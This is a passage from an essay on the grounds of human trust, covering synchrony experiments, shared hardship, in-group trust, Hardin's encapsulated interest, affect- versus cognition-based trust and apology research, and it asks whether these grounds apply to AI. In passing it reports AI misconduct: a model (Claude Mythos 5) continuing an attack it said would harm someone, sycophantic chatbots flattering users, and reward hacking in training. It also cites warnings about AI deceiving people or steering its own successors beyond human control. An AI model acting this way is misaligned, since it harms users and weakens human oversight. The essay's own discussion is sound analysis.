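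Another of Wiltermuth and Heath's experiments used a game in which each player could earn more by being selfish. Groups of three wore headphones and sang "O Canada" to a recording, and some also moved plastic cups to the music. In some groups, each person heard the song at a different speed, so they were out of time with each other. Everyone then received tokens to keep or give to the group. A kept token was worth 50 cents to its owner, while a donated token paid 25 cents to each of the three members. People who had sung in time gave more than those who had sung out of time, clearly from the second round on, and earned $6.49 on average compared with $5.79. Their trust ratings were only slightly higher, and the difference could be due to chance. They were no happier, so a good mood doesn't explain the result.

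Hardship might have a similar effect. In *Pain as Social Glue* (2014), Brock Bastian, Jolanda Jetten and Laura Ferris had small groups of students do painful tasks together. The Association for Psychological Science's *Shared Pain Brings People Together* describes the first experiment, in which 54 students searched for metal balls in a bucket of water and then held a tiring position. Some had painfully cold water and squatted against a wall, while others had room-temperature water and balanced on one leg. Those who had suffered together felt more loyal to their group. In later experiments, groups that had shared pain, including from eating a very hot chilli, also cooperated more in a number game like Wiltermuth and Heath's.

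Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Pain and sharing*, again found more cooperation after shared pain, but not after people had been in pain separately. Prochazka et al. (2022), in a replication also called *Pain as Social Glue*, found no relevant effect among 158 students in Slovakia, or among 153 in a pilot in the Czech Republic. The experiment it repeated had only 62 participants, in groups of two to six. Two people can settle on a high number more easily than six can, so differences in group size may have affected the original result. The replication used only groups of three.

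A 2020 review, *The cultural evolutionary trade-off of ritualistic synchrony*, describes more experiments that support an effect of moving together. The movements may not have to match. Cross, Wilson and Golonka (2016), in *How Moving Together Brings Us Together*, found that other kinds of coordinated movement can also make people more helpful. However, Atwood, Schachner and Mehr (2022), in *Expectancy effects threaten the inferential validity of synchrony-prosociality research*, argue that expectations may distort such studies. Participants who have just marched in step with strangers, for example, can probably guess what result the experimenter hopes for.

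If the effect is real, a march or an ordeal differs from the moods and hormones that change only the truster, because it acts on everyone who takes part. It may therefore make people more cooperative as well as more willing to trust one another. The singers in Wiltermuth and Heath's study trusted the group with their tokens and mostly did better as a result. The two veterans did not get this benefit from each other, because they had marched and shivered with different people.

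### Fair treatment from one's own group

The veterans might still expect better treatment from each other than from a stranger. Foddy, Platow and Yamagishi (2009), in *Group-Based Trust in Strangers*, tested this kind of expectation with students. Two strangers could each divide the same sum of money however they liked. One came from the participant's own university or major and the other from a different one. The participant had to choose which stranger to receive a share from, without knowing how much it would be.

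Participants strongly preferred the stranger from their own group, even when that group had the less flattering stereotype. But the preference disappeared when participants believed the stranger didn't know which group they belonged to. They seem to have expected members of their group to be generous to each other, and the shares they said they expected to receive fit this explanation. If they had simply thought that people in their own group were more generous, the stranger's ignorance should have made no difference.

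Platow, Foddy and colleagues, in *Two experimental tests of trust in in-group strangers*, found the same pattern in two further experiments, even when participants could choose not to trust anyone. One used minimal groups, which researchers create on the spot and which have no history. If people favour members of even these groups, the veterans' trust in one another may depend less on the winter they shared than they think, and more on simply belonging to the same unit.

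The theory of bounded generalized reciprocity, developed by Toshio Yamagishi and others, explains why the other person has to know about the shared membership. A 2015 review, *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, describes the theory as holding that people expect members of their group to cooperate, and that they try to keep a good reputation within it. They expect help in return from the group in general, not necessarily from the person they helped. The lender may never get his money back but may still expect another veteran to do the same for him. On this theory, a man who only notices the unit's tattoo on a stranger's arm has much less reason to trust him, because the stranger doesn't know there is a fellow member to impress.

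### A shared future

People who have been through something together often expect to meet again. The political theorist Russell Hardin thought it was most useful to understand trust in terms of such ongoing relationships. On his account, called encapsulated interest, one person trusts another because the other wants their relationship to continue and so has his own reason to take the truster's interests into account. As Hardin (2002) puts it in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests."

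A simple calculation shows how much this kind of trust can support. Suppose a plumber earns a profit of *v* from a customer each month, and the chance that the arrangement lasts another month is always *p*. The profit he can expect from the customer in future is:

*v* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

If he earns $100 a month and the chance is 95%, the customer is worth $1,900 to him. If he cares only about money, he won't cheat her out of $500, but he will cheat her out of $5,000. And if she tells him she may be moving away, so that the chance falls to 50%, she is worth only $100.

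Hardin accepts this limit. He asks who would sell a house for a legally unenforceable promise of large monthly payments over twenty years. He also doubts that people who know each other only online can usually have this kind of trust, because they deal with each other on too narrow a range of matters and can't be sure that what they have learned is true.

Encapsulated interest depends on the future, and a shared past helps mainly by making a shared future more likely. If the unit holds a reunion every spring, the borrower has a reason to post the money back, since otherwise he would have to avoid the lender or skip the reunion. If he never goes to reunions, he has little to gain by paying. Many people would pay anyway, like the receivers in the trust game who sent money back to strangers they would never meet. Hardin acknowledges that people can also trust someone's character or moral commitments,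 but thinks this is much less common.

### Insiders who cheat and outsiders who don't

In affinity fraud, a fraudster uses real or pretended membership of a group to win its members' trust. The best-known example is Bernard Madoff, a New York investment manager who confessed in December 2008 to inventing his clients' profits and paying withdrawals with other clients' money. Banks and funds around the world lost money, but many of his victims were fellow members of the American Jewish community. He was treasurer of the board of trustees at Yeshiva University, which invested with him. The foundation set up by the writer and Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel lost about $15 million.

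Madoff really did share a background, friends and institutions with these clients. Both sides knew it, and he expected to keep seeing them for years. He also had an enormous amount to lose, which didn't keep him honest and gave him a strong reason to hide what he had done. Some clients invested because people they respected already had. Like the followers of Goldman's guru, those earlier investors added little evidence that Madoff could be trusted if they too had only taken somebody's word for it.

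Trust based on a common group also disadvantages everyone outside the group. In a trust game in the 2026 study *Trusting the Voice?*, participants invested more in members of their own group than in outsiders or people whose group they didn't know. They treated outsiders and unknowns about equally, which suggests that they were favouring insiders more than punishing outsiders. A nurse who has lost her purse at the same station is still at a disadvantage because she has no winter at the base to mention, even though she may be just as likely as the veteran to repay the fare.

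A bad experience with one person can make people less willing to deal with strangers who had no part in it. In *Trust over repeated interactions* (Chang, Abascal and Baldassarri, 2026), 1,255 White Americans played a trust game with a White or Latino partner who behaved well or badly. Those who met an untrustworthy Latino partner were then less likely to choose a partner from outside their own group for the next round. The effect was strongest among people who had probably been unsure what to expect.

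### Where people place AI

People don't rate an AI system's trustworthiness as they would a stranger's, even though it has never served with anyone at a remote base. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (Zhang, Jing and Gu, 2026) asked 289 adults in China and 288 in the United States to rate different people and two kinds of AI from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 5 (very trustworthy).

| Rated | China | United States |
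|---|---|---|
| Family, familiar relatives and close friends | 4.53 | 4.37 |
| AI with a physical body, such as a robot vacuum cleaner | 4.05 | 3.46 |
| AI without one, such as a chatbot | 3.87 | 3.26 |
| Ordinary friends and unfamiliar relatives | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Strangers | 2.34 | 2.29 |

In both countries, participants rated AI above strangers and below close friends. The Chinese participants rated it well above ordinary friends, while the Americans rated chatbots and ordinary friends about the same. People who trusted other people more also tended to trust AI slightly more, which doesn't fit the idea that AI mainly attracts people who have given up on human advisers.

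The participants were mostly well-educated people in their twenties and thirties who answer surveys online, and they rated each kind of AI on a single question. The examples may also have confused them, because the list of AI with a body included smart speakers, drones and military robots, but the list of AI without a body included Tmall Genie, which is a smart speaker.

A bigger difficulty is that participants weren't told what they were trusting each party to do. Someone may trust a vacuum cleaner to clean the floor and an ordinary friend to feed the cat, and rate both a 3. The survey therefore doesn't show that people would confide in a chatbot before a friend, though it does suggest that they can rate something as fairly trustworthy without any shared history with it.

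### What could stand in for a shared past

Grover's answer was context, or how much text a model can process. A chatbot with access to a traveller's calendar, tickets and location can tell him that the last train leaves in nine minutes from another platform. Such information makes the chatbot's advice more useful, as it would any adviser's. It can also make the advice less independent, because a model given a user's opinions may adapt its answers to them.

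Training on human writing gives a model something more like the veterans' knowledge of the rules. It has learned from soldiers' memoirs, letters and forum posts, and can work out that "I'll sort you out on payday" is a promise to repay a loan. A user can rely on it to understand a great deal without explanation. But as with the borrower, understanding a promise doesn't by itself make the model likely to keep one.

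A chatbot with memory comes closer to having a relationship with its user. It typically stores notes on earlier conversations, or searches the conversations themselves, and adds the relevant parts to the text the model works from. It resembles a new doctor who has read the patient's file. She can ask about his knee without being told about it, but she wasn't there when he hurt it. The company can also delete the notes, or give them to a newer model that took no part in the conversations.

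Past dealings can still be good evidence. In *Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless*, people played 50 rounds of a trust game with partners described as human or AI, and adjusted how much they invested based on how the partner behaved. They were learning from the partner's record, and a user who has checked 50 of a chatbot's answers has the same kind of evidence, even if the chatbot remembers none of them.

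None of these substitutes reproduces the shared change that people may go through when they march or suffer together. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night through a divorce may feel that the two of them went through it together, but the experience changes only the user. The underlying model stays the same unless the company later trains it on the conversations.

The expectations that come with belonging to a group carry over to AI only partly. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) note that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. They describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot. The bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when the partners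 learned they were playing with bots. A user can also tell a chatbot which university she attended, which gives it the knowledge that mattered to Foddy and colleagues' participants but doesn't give it a reputation among the university's graduates.

The company behind a chatbot has an interest in keeping its customers, so Hardin's account might apply to the company even if it doesn't apply to the model. But wanting a customer to return is not quite the same as wanting her to do well. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to a model that flattered them. The same problem exists between people, but a customer who subscribes to an agreeable chatbot may never find out that its advice was bad.

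### Knowing about an experience and having had it

Many people would say a chatbot can't understand grief or war because it hasn't lived through them. For someone deciding whether to trust another, the practical question is whether having had an experience helps predict what the other will do.

When a person knows about an experience, that is often evidence that they had it. Someone who remembers that the heating at an army base failed on Christmas Eve was probably there. If nine in ten of the soldiers who were there would remember this, and only one in a thousand other people would know it, then the soldiers are 900 times as likely to know it, which makes the memory strong evidence. A model's knowledge of the same event shows only that somebody wrote about it and that the text ended up in the model's training data or notes.

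Shared experience may not matter much for giving advice. A midwife with no children may know more about labour than a mother of one, because she has attended hundreds of births. A model trained on thousands of accounts of bereavement might likewise give a more accurate answer than one widow about which months people find hardest. The widow knows her own grief and may wrongly assume that her friend's will be the same.

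It is harder to infer how someone will behave from what they know. A historian who has spent ten years with the unit's letters may know more about that winter than either veteran, but the lender learns very little from this about whether the historian pays his debts. AISI's replays showed a similar gap between knowledge and conduct in Claude Mythos 5, which continued an attack even though, when asked, it often said the attack would harm a real person.

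A person's experience is also an uncertain guide to how they will behave. A soldier who went hungry at the base may have learned to share his food or to hide it, and a recruit whom older soldiers bullied may go on to protect the next recruits or to bully them. The lender can still use the experience as a guide because he has known many people who served and has some idea of how they usually turn out. Nobody is that familiar with what training does to a model, so even if training counted as an experience, a user couldn't use it to predict the model's behaviour the way the lender uses the winter at the base.

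### The "nothing to lose" argument

One argument in the AI safety debate has four premises and the stronger conclusion that the kind of trust people have in each other does not arise with AI at all.

1. People can't see each other's intentions, so trust between them must rest on something else. It rests on the way that groups notice bad behaviour and push back against it, through blame, gossip, punishment and long memories.
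2. This correction runs on costs that people feel. Guilt hurts, exclusion is frightening, and anger makes people punish a cheat even when it costs them something.
3. An AI system has nothing to lose in this sense. It feels no guilt, and its survival has never depended on staying in anyone's good graces.
4. Training can't supply what is missing, because most of the mechanism was never put into words.

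The argument is consistent with people depending on bridges and calculators, which feel nothing. It is not a claim that AI is dangerous, and it leaves open whether AI might deserve this kind of trust in future.

There is good evidence that groups correct their members. In an experiment published in 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had people contribute to a shared fund. When players could pay to fine those who gave too little, they did, although they would never meet those players again, and contributions rose. Without fines, contributions fell. But group correction can't fully explain trust, since the lender probably trusts some of his old comrades and not others, although the same group would punish any of them. The receivers in the trust game also returned money when nobody could punish them or find out who they were.

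A defender could reply that those receivers had learned to feel guilty because groups had punished them as children. That may be true, but then a disposition the receiver already had protected the sender, and the first premise is about where such dispositions come from. The premise also fits awkwardly with the idea of trust. Hardin points out that there is no point in speaking of trust when the other person is acting at gunpoint, and the more reliably a group punishes cheats, the less its members need to trust each other.

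The second premise is right about people, but mistakes can be corrected even when the person or system that made them doesn't feel the consequences. After an air crash, investigators may trace the cause to an autopilot, which feels nothing. Engineers then redesign it, and regulators ground the planes that still have the old version. Somebody has to care about the failure and have the power to act on it, but it doesn't have to be the one that failed.

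Having something to lose can also lead people to deceive others. It gave Madoff a reason to keep his fraud going, and it can make a surgeon hide a mistake from a patient. The argument's defenders likewise warn that an AI system with a drive to survive but no dependence on people would have a motive to deceive them.

On the third premise, nobody knows for certain whether AI systems feel anything, but there is no good evidence that fear or guilt makes them behave well. Training makes bad answers less likely, but it doesn't work like a friend's disapproval. If a user scolds a chatbot for a careless answer, it will usually apologise, but it may give the next user the same answer.

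The fourth premise is the weakest, because a language model doesn't learn only from rules that somebody has stated. Most English speakers would say "a big red balloon" and not "a red big balloon", though few of them could give the rule, and models get it right because they have learned from many examples. People often can't explain their moral judgements either. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that such judgements usually come first and the reasons afterwards. But people write down a great deal of their blame and gossip, in novels, apologies and restaurant reviews, and a model could learn from these when people would be uneasy without anyone having explained why. What happened at AISI gives some reason to doubt that it would then act accordingly.

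### Correction from outside

If a system doesn't correct itself, people can correct it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. A developer can retrain a model, a court can make the developer pay damages, and a regulator can restrict what the developer sells. According to the "nothing to lose" argument, such pressure is what keeps current systems behaving acceptably, but it doesn't make the systems themselves proper objects of trust.

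Part of this disagreement is about words. Baier might say that the user relies on the system and trusts the people responsible for it. Hardin similarly says that people often deal with those they wouldn't trust in any strong sense if a third party vouches for them, as when a neighbour recommends a plumber or a professional body tests its members.

Some users may already think about AI in this way. In a 2026 study, *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, people who generally trusted others expressed less distrust of AI. The researchers suggest that such people think programmers are unlikely to make AI do bad things on purpose. But the same people also expressed slightly less trust in AI, so this explanation is only a guess.

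The more important disagreement is about how well outside correction works. Somebody has to notice the fault. The lender will know if he isn't repaid, but a user may rate a conversation highly even though the chatbot flattered him into breaking with his sister. The people who correct faults also have their own interests. A company may earn more from the behaviour it ought to correct, whereas a veterans' association gains nothing when one member cheats another. Courts and regulators can help if they learn about the problem, which is hard when the conversations are private.

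Outside correction also requires people to stay in charge of it. The argument's defenders worry most about a time when AI systems design their own successors, because people would then no longer fully control which behaviours survive from one version to the next. A veterans' association would have a similar problem if its members could rewrite the rules after each complaint, although they would still have to face one another.

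## Whether the four grounds are separate, and what they leave out

Grover pairs each ground of trust with its own feature of AI, as if developers could improve the features one by one and each improvement would bring more trust. This makes sense only if the grounds are separate in some way. They could have different causes, so that an event can strengthen one without changing the others. They could provide different evidence, so that someone who already has one ground still learns something from another. Or they could fail in different ways, so that each protects against risks that the others don't.

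### Different causes

Researchers have mostly tested a simpler division, between affect-based trust, which rests on care, and cognition-based trust, which rests on judged competence. *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995) surveyed 194 managers and professionals. They were students and graduates of a Californian business programme and two colleagues of each, one they worked well with and one they worked with less well. Participants rated how far they agreed with 11 statements about a colleague. One statement about care was that both people would feel a loss if one of them was transferred and they could no longer work together. One about competence was that the colleague's track record gave no reason for doubt.

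A statistical model with two kinds of trust fitted the answers better than a model with one, although people who scored high on one kind usually scored high on the other (a correlation of 0.63). The two kinds also went with different facts about the colleague:

| Fact about the colleague | Correlation with affect-based trust | Correlation with cognition-based trust |
|---|---|---|
| How often the two dealt with each other | 0.39 | 0.19 |
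| How much personal interest and help the colleague reported giving | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| How well the colleague performed, usually according to a superior | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Whether the two had the same ethnic background | −0.02 | −0.05 |

McAllister had expected cognition-based trust to depend on a colleague's reliability, ethnic similarity and postgraduate education, but none of these predicted it. The way reliability was measured may explain why it had no predictive value. Colleagues rated their own reliability and gave themselves 6.2 out of 7 on average, which left little variation that could predict trust.

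Chua, Ingram and Morris (2008), in *From the Head and the Heart*, found a similar division in managers' professional networks. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Trust and Leadership Communications*, 101 managers each listed up to 24 important contacts and reported how far they could rely on each person to complete a task and how comfortable they would be sharing their problems and hopes with that person. Managers had more affect-based trust in friends and more cognition-based trust in people who gave them advice about tasks. They had more cognition-based trust but less affect-based trust in people who provided money or other economic resources.

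Managers also felt closer to contacts who got on well with the rest of their network, but did not think them more competent. Bad relations lowered only cognition-based trust, perhaps because managers took a colleague's quarrels as a sign that he was hard to work with. The division may depend partly on culture. Chua, Morris and Ingram later compared Chinese and American managers in *Guanxi versus networking* (2009) and found that a contact's ties to other people raised cognition-based trust only among the Chinese managers.

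Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, doubt that this research has measured two kinds of trust. They reviewed 184 studies, most of which used McAllister's statements, and asked 31 experts to classify each statement as cognitive, affective or something else. The experts classified the supposedly affective statements as affective only 43% of the time. Most thought the statement about feeling a loss was about emotion, but only three thought so of a statement about being able to discuss difficulties at work. Legood and colleagues conclude that the statements mostly measure beliefs about a relationship, and that researchers have largely neglected emotion.

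The two scores also rise and fall together. After correcting for measurement error, Legood and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 for trust in leaders and 0.69 for trust in teammates, and they cite an earlier analysis that found 0.76 in teams. Neither kind of trust was clearly better at predicting outcomes such as job satisfaction and performance.

This is a serious problem for the questionnaires, but two things can have different causes and still be highly correlated. In a primary school, taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but teaching children words doesn't make them taller. An experiment can test whether two things are separate by changing one and checking whether the other changes. In Pesch and Koenig's experiment, keeping commitments to young children affected their willingness to share but not their willingness to learn, and printed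 arguments alone persuaded some of Trouche and colleagues' readers. So the grounds can work separately, but in an ordinary friendship or office they usually occur together, because the person who helps is often also the one who explains things and has been there for years.

### How strongly each ground goes with trust

*How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) combined 338 studies of trust between people. The table shows how closely various features correlated with how trustworthy people thought someone was. None of the features exactly matches one of the four grounds.

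| Feature | Nearest ground | Correlation | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belonging to the same group | Shared social experience | 0.57 | 13 |
| Transparency | Elicited reasoning | 0.48 | 2 |
| Shared mental models (understanding the work in the same way) | Shared social experience | 0.42 | 33 |
| Expertise | Accurate advice | 0.41 | 14 |
| Team cohesion | Emotional connection | 0.37 | 44 |
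| Reliability | Accurate advice | 0.32 | 11 |
| Frequency of interaction | Emotional connection | 0.16 | 10 |
| Time spent working together | Shared social experience | 0.10 | 22 |

People who trust their colleagues may come to identify more with the group, so the correlation doesn't show that belonging to the same group matters more than being good at the job. In experiments, where researchers chose which group a person came from, people trusted members of their own group only 0.21 standard deviations more than outsiders (equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10), and chance could explain the difference. The only experimental effects that chance could not easily explain were those of a good reputation (0.37 standard deviations) and closeness (0.22). When people rated a supervisor, trust had almost no correlation with belonging to the same group (−0.01), but a correlation of 0.57 with expertise.

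The figure for transparency comes from two samples, although Hancock and colleagues found a similar figure, 0.45, in eight samples of people rating supervisors. Transparency is also broader than giving reasons, because a manager can be open about a decision she has no good reason for.

The low figure for time spent working together may reflect trust rising in some cases and falling in others. People who share an office for ten years learn which colleagues they can depend on and which they can't, so the average level of trust may hardly change even if everyone's judgement has become much more accurate.

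### Different evidence

Two grounds that feel different can rest on the same facts. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a new colleague is reliable. He then meets every deadline for a year, which a reliable person is four times as likely to do as an unreliable one, so she should now be 80% sure. She has also grown fond of him. If she likes him because he meets his deadlines, she should stay at 80%, because her fondness adds no new evidence. If she counts it by mistake as a second, equally strong sign, she will reach 94%. Her fondness would be separate evidence if it came from something else, such as his covering her work without being asked when her mother was ill.

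McAllister thinks bonds at work usually grow out of reliability, because people want to know that a colleague is dependable before they invest any emotion. If so, double counting should be common. The survey can't confirm this order, since it measured both kinds of trust at about the same time. McAllister also points out that affection can outlast its original basis. A bond may therefore reflect a record that is several years out of date.

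With an AI system, the grounds are even less independent, because one company can shape several of them at once. If it trains a chatbot on users' approval, the chatbot may learn a kind manner, clear explanations and agreeable conclusions from the same ratings, so these aren't three independent signs that its advice is good. Some grounds may even conflict. When researchers retrained models to sound warmer, the models became less accurate. A record that outsiders have checked against known answers is more independent, because a wrong diagnosis is counted as wrong even if users approve of it.

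### Different ways of failing

A surgeon may be curt and forget her patients' names, and nobody on the ward may like her, but very few of her patients have complications. One of her patients may have a friend who would do anything for him but who loses her keys, misses trains and leaves pans on the stove.

The grounds are clearly separate in the sense that having more of one does not make up for lacking another. A patient can sensibly trust his surgeon with an operation and a forgetful friend with his fears about it, but he shouldn't put the friend in charge of his tablets. The surgeon's record gives him reason to expect a skilful operation, and liking her more would not make it any safer. The friend's love protects him against gossip and exploitation, but it won't help her remember his eight o'clock pill. The surgeon's record also doesn't show that she operates only on people who need it,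 so he has to ask for her reasons and perhaps take them to another doctor. A man who had the same operation last year may be unable to judge the surgeon's skill or whether the patient needs surgery, but he can tell the patient how hard it is to climb stairs afterwards.

People also lose trust in someone's honesty differently from how they lose trust in their skill. In the 1980s, the psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston argued that people give most weight to the behaviour that best distinguishes one sort of person from another. This is usually bad behaviour when they are judging honesty, and often good behaviour when they are judging skill.

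A single failure can be much stronger evidence about someone's honesty than about their skill. Suppose that in any given year an honest treasurer has a one in 1,000 chance of stealing from the club and a dishonest one has a one in ten chance. A theft is then 100 times as likely to come from the dishonest treasurer, but a year without theft is only about 1.1 times as likely to come from the honest one, so one theft can outweigh decades of honest bookkeeping. Now suppose that a skilled violinist plays a difficult concerto well 80% of the time and an unskilled one does so 1% of the time. A good performance is 80 times as likely to come from the skilled violinist, but a bad one is only about 5 times as likely to come from the unskilled one, so a violinist's reputation for skill can survive a bad performance.

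The rule for skill holds only when the task is hard. Nearly every competent pharmacist knows the common drug interactions, so a mistake about one of them is strong evidence of incompetence. This may be why Yaniv and Kleinberger found that bad advice hurts a reputation more than good advice helps it, even though giving good advice depends on ability.

### Apology and denial

The same difference affects how people repair trust. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, compared apologies and denials as responses to an accusation. An apology admits guilt, which should lower trust, but it also expresses regret, which suggests that the person will behave better in future, while a denial does neither. In two experiments, apologising repaired trust better when the accusation concerned competence, and denying worked better when it concerned integrity. Fuoli et al.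 report that experiments on trust between people have consistently found this pattern.

An accountant accused of misunderstanding a tax rule, for example, may do well to admit it and take a course. If her client accuses her of hiding income on purpose, an admission confirms that she was dishonest, and her regret will reassure few people. Kim and colleagues also found that people trusted the accused more if they had apologised and were later shown to be guilty, or had denied the accusation and were later shown to be innocent.

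However, weak evidence can sometimes repair trust. Dishonest people have as much reason to deny an accusation as honest people do, so a bare denial should change a listener's mind very little. The experiments also involved people who hardly knew each other, and an old friend's denial might count for more or less, depending on what he had denied before.

These habits of judgement work badly for AI. Models' skills are so uneven that one brilliant answer is weaker evidence of a model's general ability than one well-played concerto is of a violinist's. A chatbot's apology is not a sign of improvement unless the developer changes the model. A company that admits a fault, explains it and releases a corrected version is more like the accountant who takes the course.

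### One attitude with many grounds

If different grounds protect against different risks, there may be no single right basis for trust. Pope (2024), in *The Conditions of Trust*, defends this view, called pluralism, against monism, which holds that all trust has the same necessary conditions. Baier's account, based on good will, and Hardin's, based on encapsulated interest, are both monist.

Pope's main argument is that counterexamples are too easy to find. A traveller in a strange city asks a passer-by for directions and follows them. She knows nothing about his good will or reliability, and he has no interest in seeing her again, but it seems natural to say she trusts him. Pope therefore separates the attitude of trust, which is a disposition to rely on someone, from the many different grounds that can support it.

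The distinction between trust and its grounds doesn't depend on Pope's definition of trust as a disposition to rely. Baier could object that this definition asks too little, because Kant's neighbours were disposed to rely on him when they set their clocks by him, without trusting him. But the distinction also holds if trust is a willingness to be vulnerable.

Pluralism does not make every ground appropriate. Pope imagines a patient who learns that her dentist disdains his patients, though he works tirelessly because he loves dentistry and needs the money. She feels that he has broken her trust, and he replies that he is trustworthy as a dentist. Describing how people trust can't settle their disagreement, which is about what her trust should have rested on. Pope likewise argues that people can trust AI and that the important question is whether they should.

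### Trust from obligation

Pluralism also leaves room for grounds that Grover does not mention. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer argue that people often trust because they feel they ought to. In their version of the trust game, a player can keep $5 or give it to a stranger. If the player gives it away, the $5 becomes $20, and the stranger either returns $10 or keeps everything.

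In two studies, players thought on average that the stranger had a 45% or 59% chance of returning the money. They said they would need a 62% or 75% chance of winning to bet $5 to win $10 in a lottery. By their own answers, only 30% should have given the money away, but 64% did so in one study and 56% in the other. Kindness doesn't seem to explain the difference, because people were no more willing to bet on a coin toss when a win would also pay $10 to somebody else.

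Dunning and colleagues think that players don't want to insult the stranger by implying that he is dishonest. To test this, they made some strangers toss a coin to decide whether to return the money. The players' odds were slightly better than before, but the share who gave up their money fell from 67% to 44%. Players who expected to feel tense or guilty about refusing were the most likely to trust. In one set of studies, 41% of those who trusted said they didn't want to or were unsure whether they wanted to.

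A player who hands over the money out of politeness, expecting to lose it, acts as if they trust the stranger but does not meet Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, which requires a positive expectation. Feeling obliged to hand over the money also gives the player no evidence about whether the stranger will return it. Acting on that feeling still had good results in these studies, since 79% of strangers in one and 90% in the other returned the money.

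The coin-toss result suggests this ground is weaker with AI. If a user thinks a chatbot has no character to insult, she can ignore its advice without feeling rude. That may be an advantage. Dunning and colleagues describe research in which clients found it harder to reject a financial adviser who had disclosed a conflict of interest, because rejecting the advice seemed to question the adviser's sincerity. But people apply many social norms to computers, and a chatbot that acted hurt when users doubted it might bring the obligation back.

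### A disposition to trust

Some people trust more readily than others, whoever they are dealing with. Kim and colleagues mention this disposition as one reason strangers often start with a surprising amount of trust in each other. Its effect on judgements of a particular person is modest. Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 across ten samples, which was lower than they expected. They suggest that experience with a person soon overrides the general tendency.

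Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a trusting person starts out 90% sure that an adviser is trustworthy, and a wary person starts out 50% sure. Both then see a sign that is three times as likely if the adviser is trustworthy as if the adviser is not. The trusting person is now 96% sure and the wary person is 75% sure. After five independent signs of that strength, both are more than 99% sure.

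A disposition to trust can extend to AI because it is a trait of the user and requires nothing of the system. For the same reason, it is no evidence of whether the system deserves trust. It should have the most influence on people who never check a chatbot's answers, since nothing corrects their initial level of trust.

### Institutional guarantees

Passengers board a plane without meeting the pilot. They have no bond with her, haven't asked her for reasons, don't know her record and may have nothing in common with her. They rely on the airline, the licensing authority and the law. Kim and colleagues call this institution-based trust, the belief that impersonal structures such as regulations make a good outcome likely. McAllister similarly describes professional credentials as guarantees that somebody meets a wider community's standards. Postgraduate degrees did not predict trust in the survey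 of managers, but these managers already worked together and had better grounds for trust.

A licence and a liability rule work differently. A licence keeps some bad candidates out, so it raises the chance that whoever turns up is competent. Liability may also make people more careful, but part of its effect is to reduce what the truster can lose. Suppose that good advice would gain a woman $1,000 and bad advice would cost her $9,000. Following the advice is worthwhile on average if the chance that it is good exceeds:

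loss / (gain + loss) = 9,000 / 10,000 = 90%

If the adviser has to repay $6,000 of any loss, she risks only $3,000, and the required chance falls to 3,000/4,000, or 75%. She then needs less confidence to follow the advice, even if it is no better than before.

Institutional guarantees could help users of AI more than any other ground missing from Grover's list, because they don't require the system to have feelings, motives or a past. A company that sells tax software can promise to pay any fine the software causes, and that promise has some value even to a customer who thinks nobody can trust a machine.

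Licensing would be harder to copy for AI, because models' skills are too uneven for one exam to be good evidence of them all, and a licence would have to apply to a particular version of a model. Liability avoids some of these problems because it applies only after harm has happened, but then the injured person has to prove what caused it. If a man skips a knee operation on a chatbot's advice and still limps two years later, he would have to show that the operation would have helped.

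## Whether "people are black boxes too" justifies trusting AI

A patient can't look inside his doctor's head to see why she advised against surgery, and nobody can yet fully explain a language model's answer from the calculations behind it. Some people think this likeness justifies trusting AI. Their argument has three premises:

1. People can't see into one another's minds.
2. They still properly trust one another on outward signs, such as a frank answer, a sensible reason or a kind manner.
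3. AI systems show the same signs.

It concludes that people may properly trust AI systems on those signs too.

The first premise is roughly right, and the third is often true. But the second is about signs that people give, so the conclusion follows only if those signs mean as much when a machine gives them. Most of the dispute is about this unstated assumption.

### The charge of a double standard

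*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) makes the most careful case for treating people and machines alike. It is about how much explanation people should demand from programs that help decide matters such as loans and parole.

Zerilli and colleagues argue that, for most purposes, a decision can be explained well enough without describing the inner workings of whoever or whatever made it. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, those reasons are a good explanation, although they leave out everything that happened in her brain. An insurer's program can produce the same kind of explanation, for example that a driver would have got the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. In their view, critics who insist on inspecting a program's inner workings are asking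 for something that no judge could provide, and the standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a program makes the decision.

They also reply to two reasons for being stricter with machines. The first is that a single program may decide millions of cases, but they answer that a supreme court's rulings also bind millions of people, so wide influence is a reason to be strict with both. The second is that nobody can punish a program. They answer that people need the threat of punishment because their motives can make them behave badly, and that machines have no such motives. This answer suits a program that scores loan applications better than it suits today's language models, because developers train these partly with rewards, and a badly designed reward can encourage bad behaviour. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training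 tasks that did this.

There is some evidence that people apply a double standard. Bonezzi (2022) reports three experiments in which people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers attribute this to people's mistaken belief that they understand how others decide. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that scientists can take responsibility for results from AI systems they don't fully understand, and that critics overlook how opaque people are too.

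But a single standard would not justify trusting a chatbot just because it sounds like a good doctor. Zerilli and colleagues want regular performance reviews for both people and machines wherever the stakes are high. Medical schools examine doctors before patients meet them, so a patient who trusts his doctor's manner is also depending on those exams.

### Different kinds of black box

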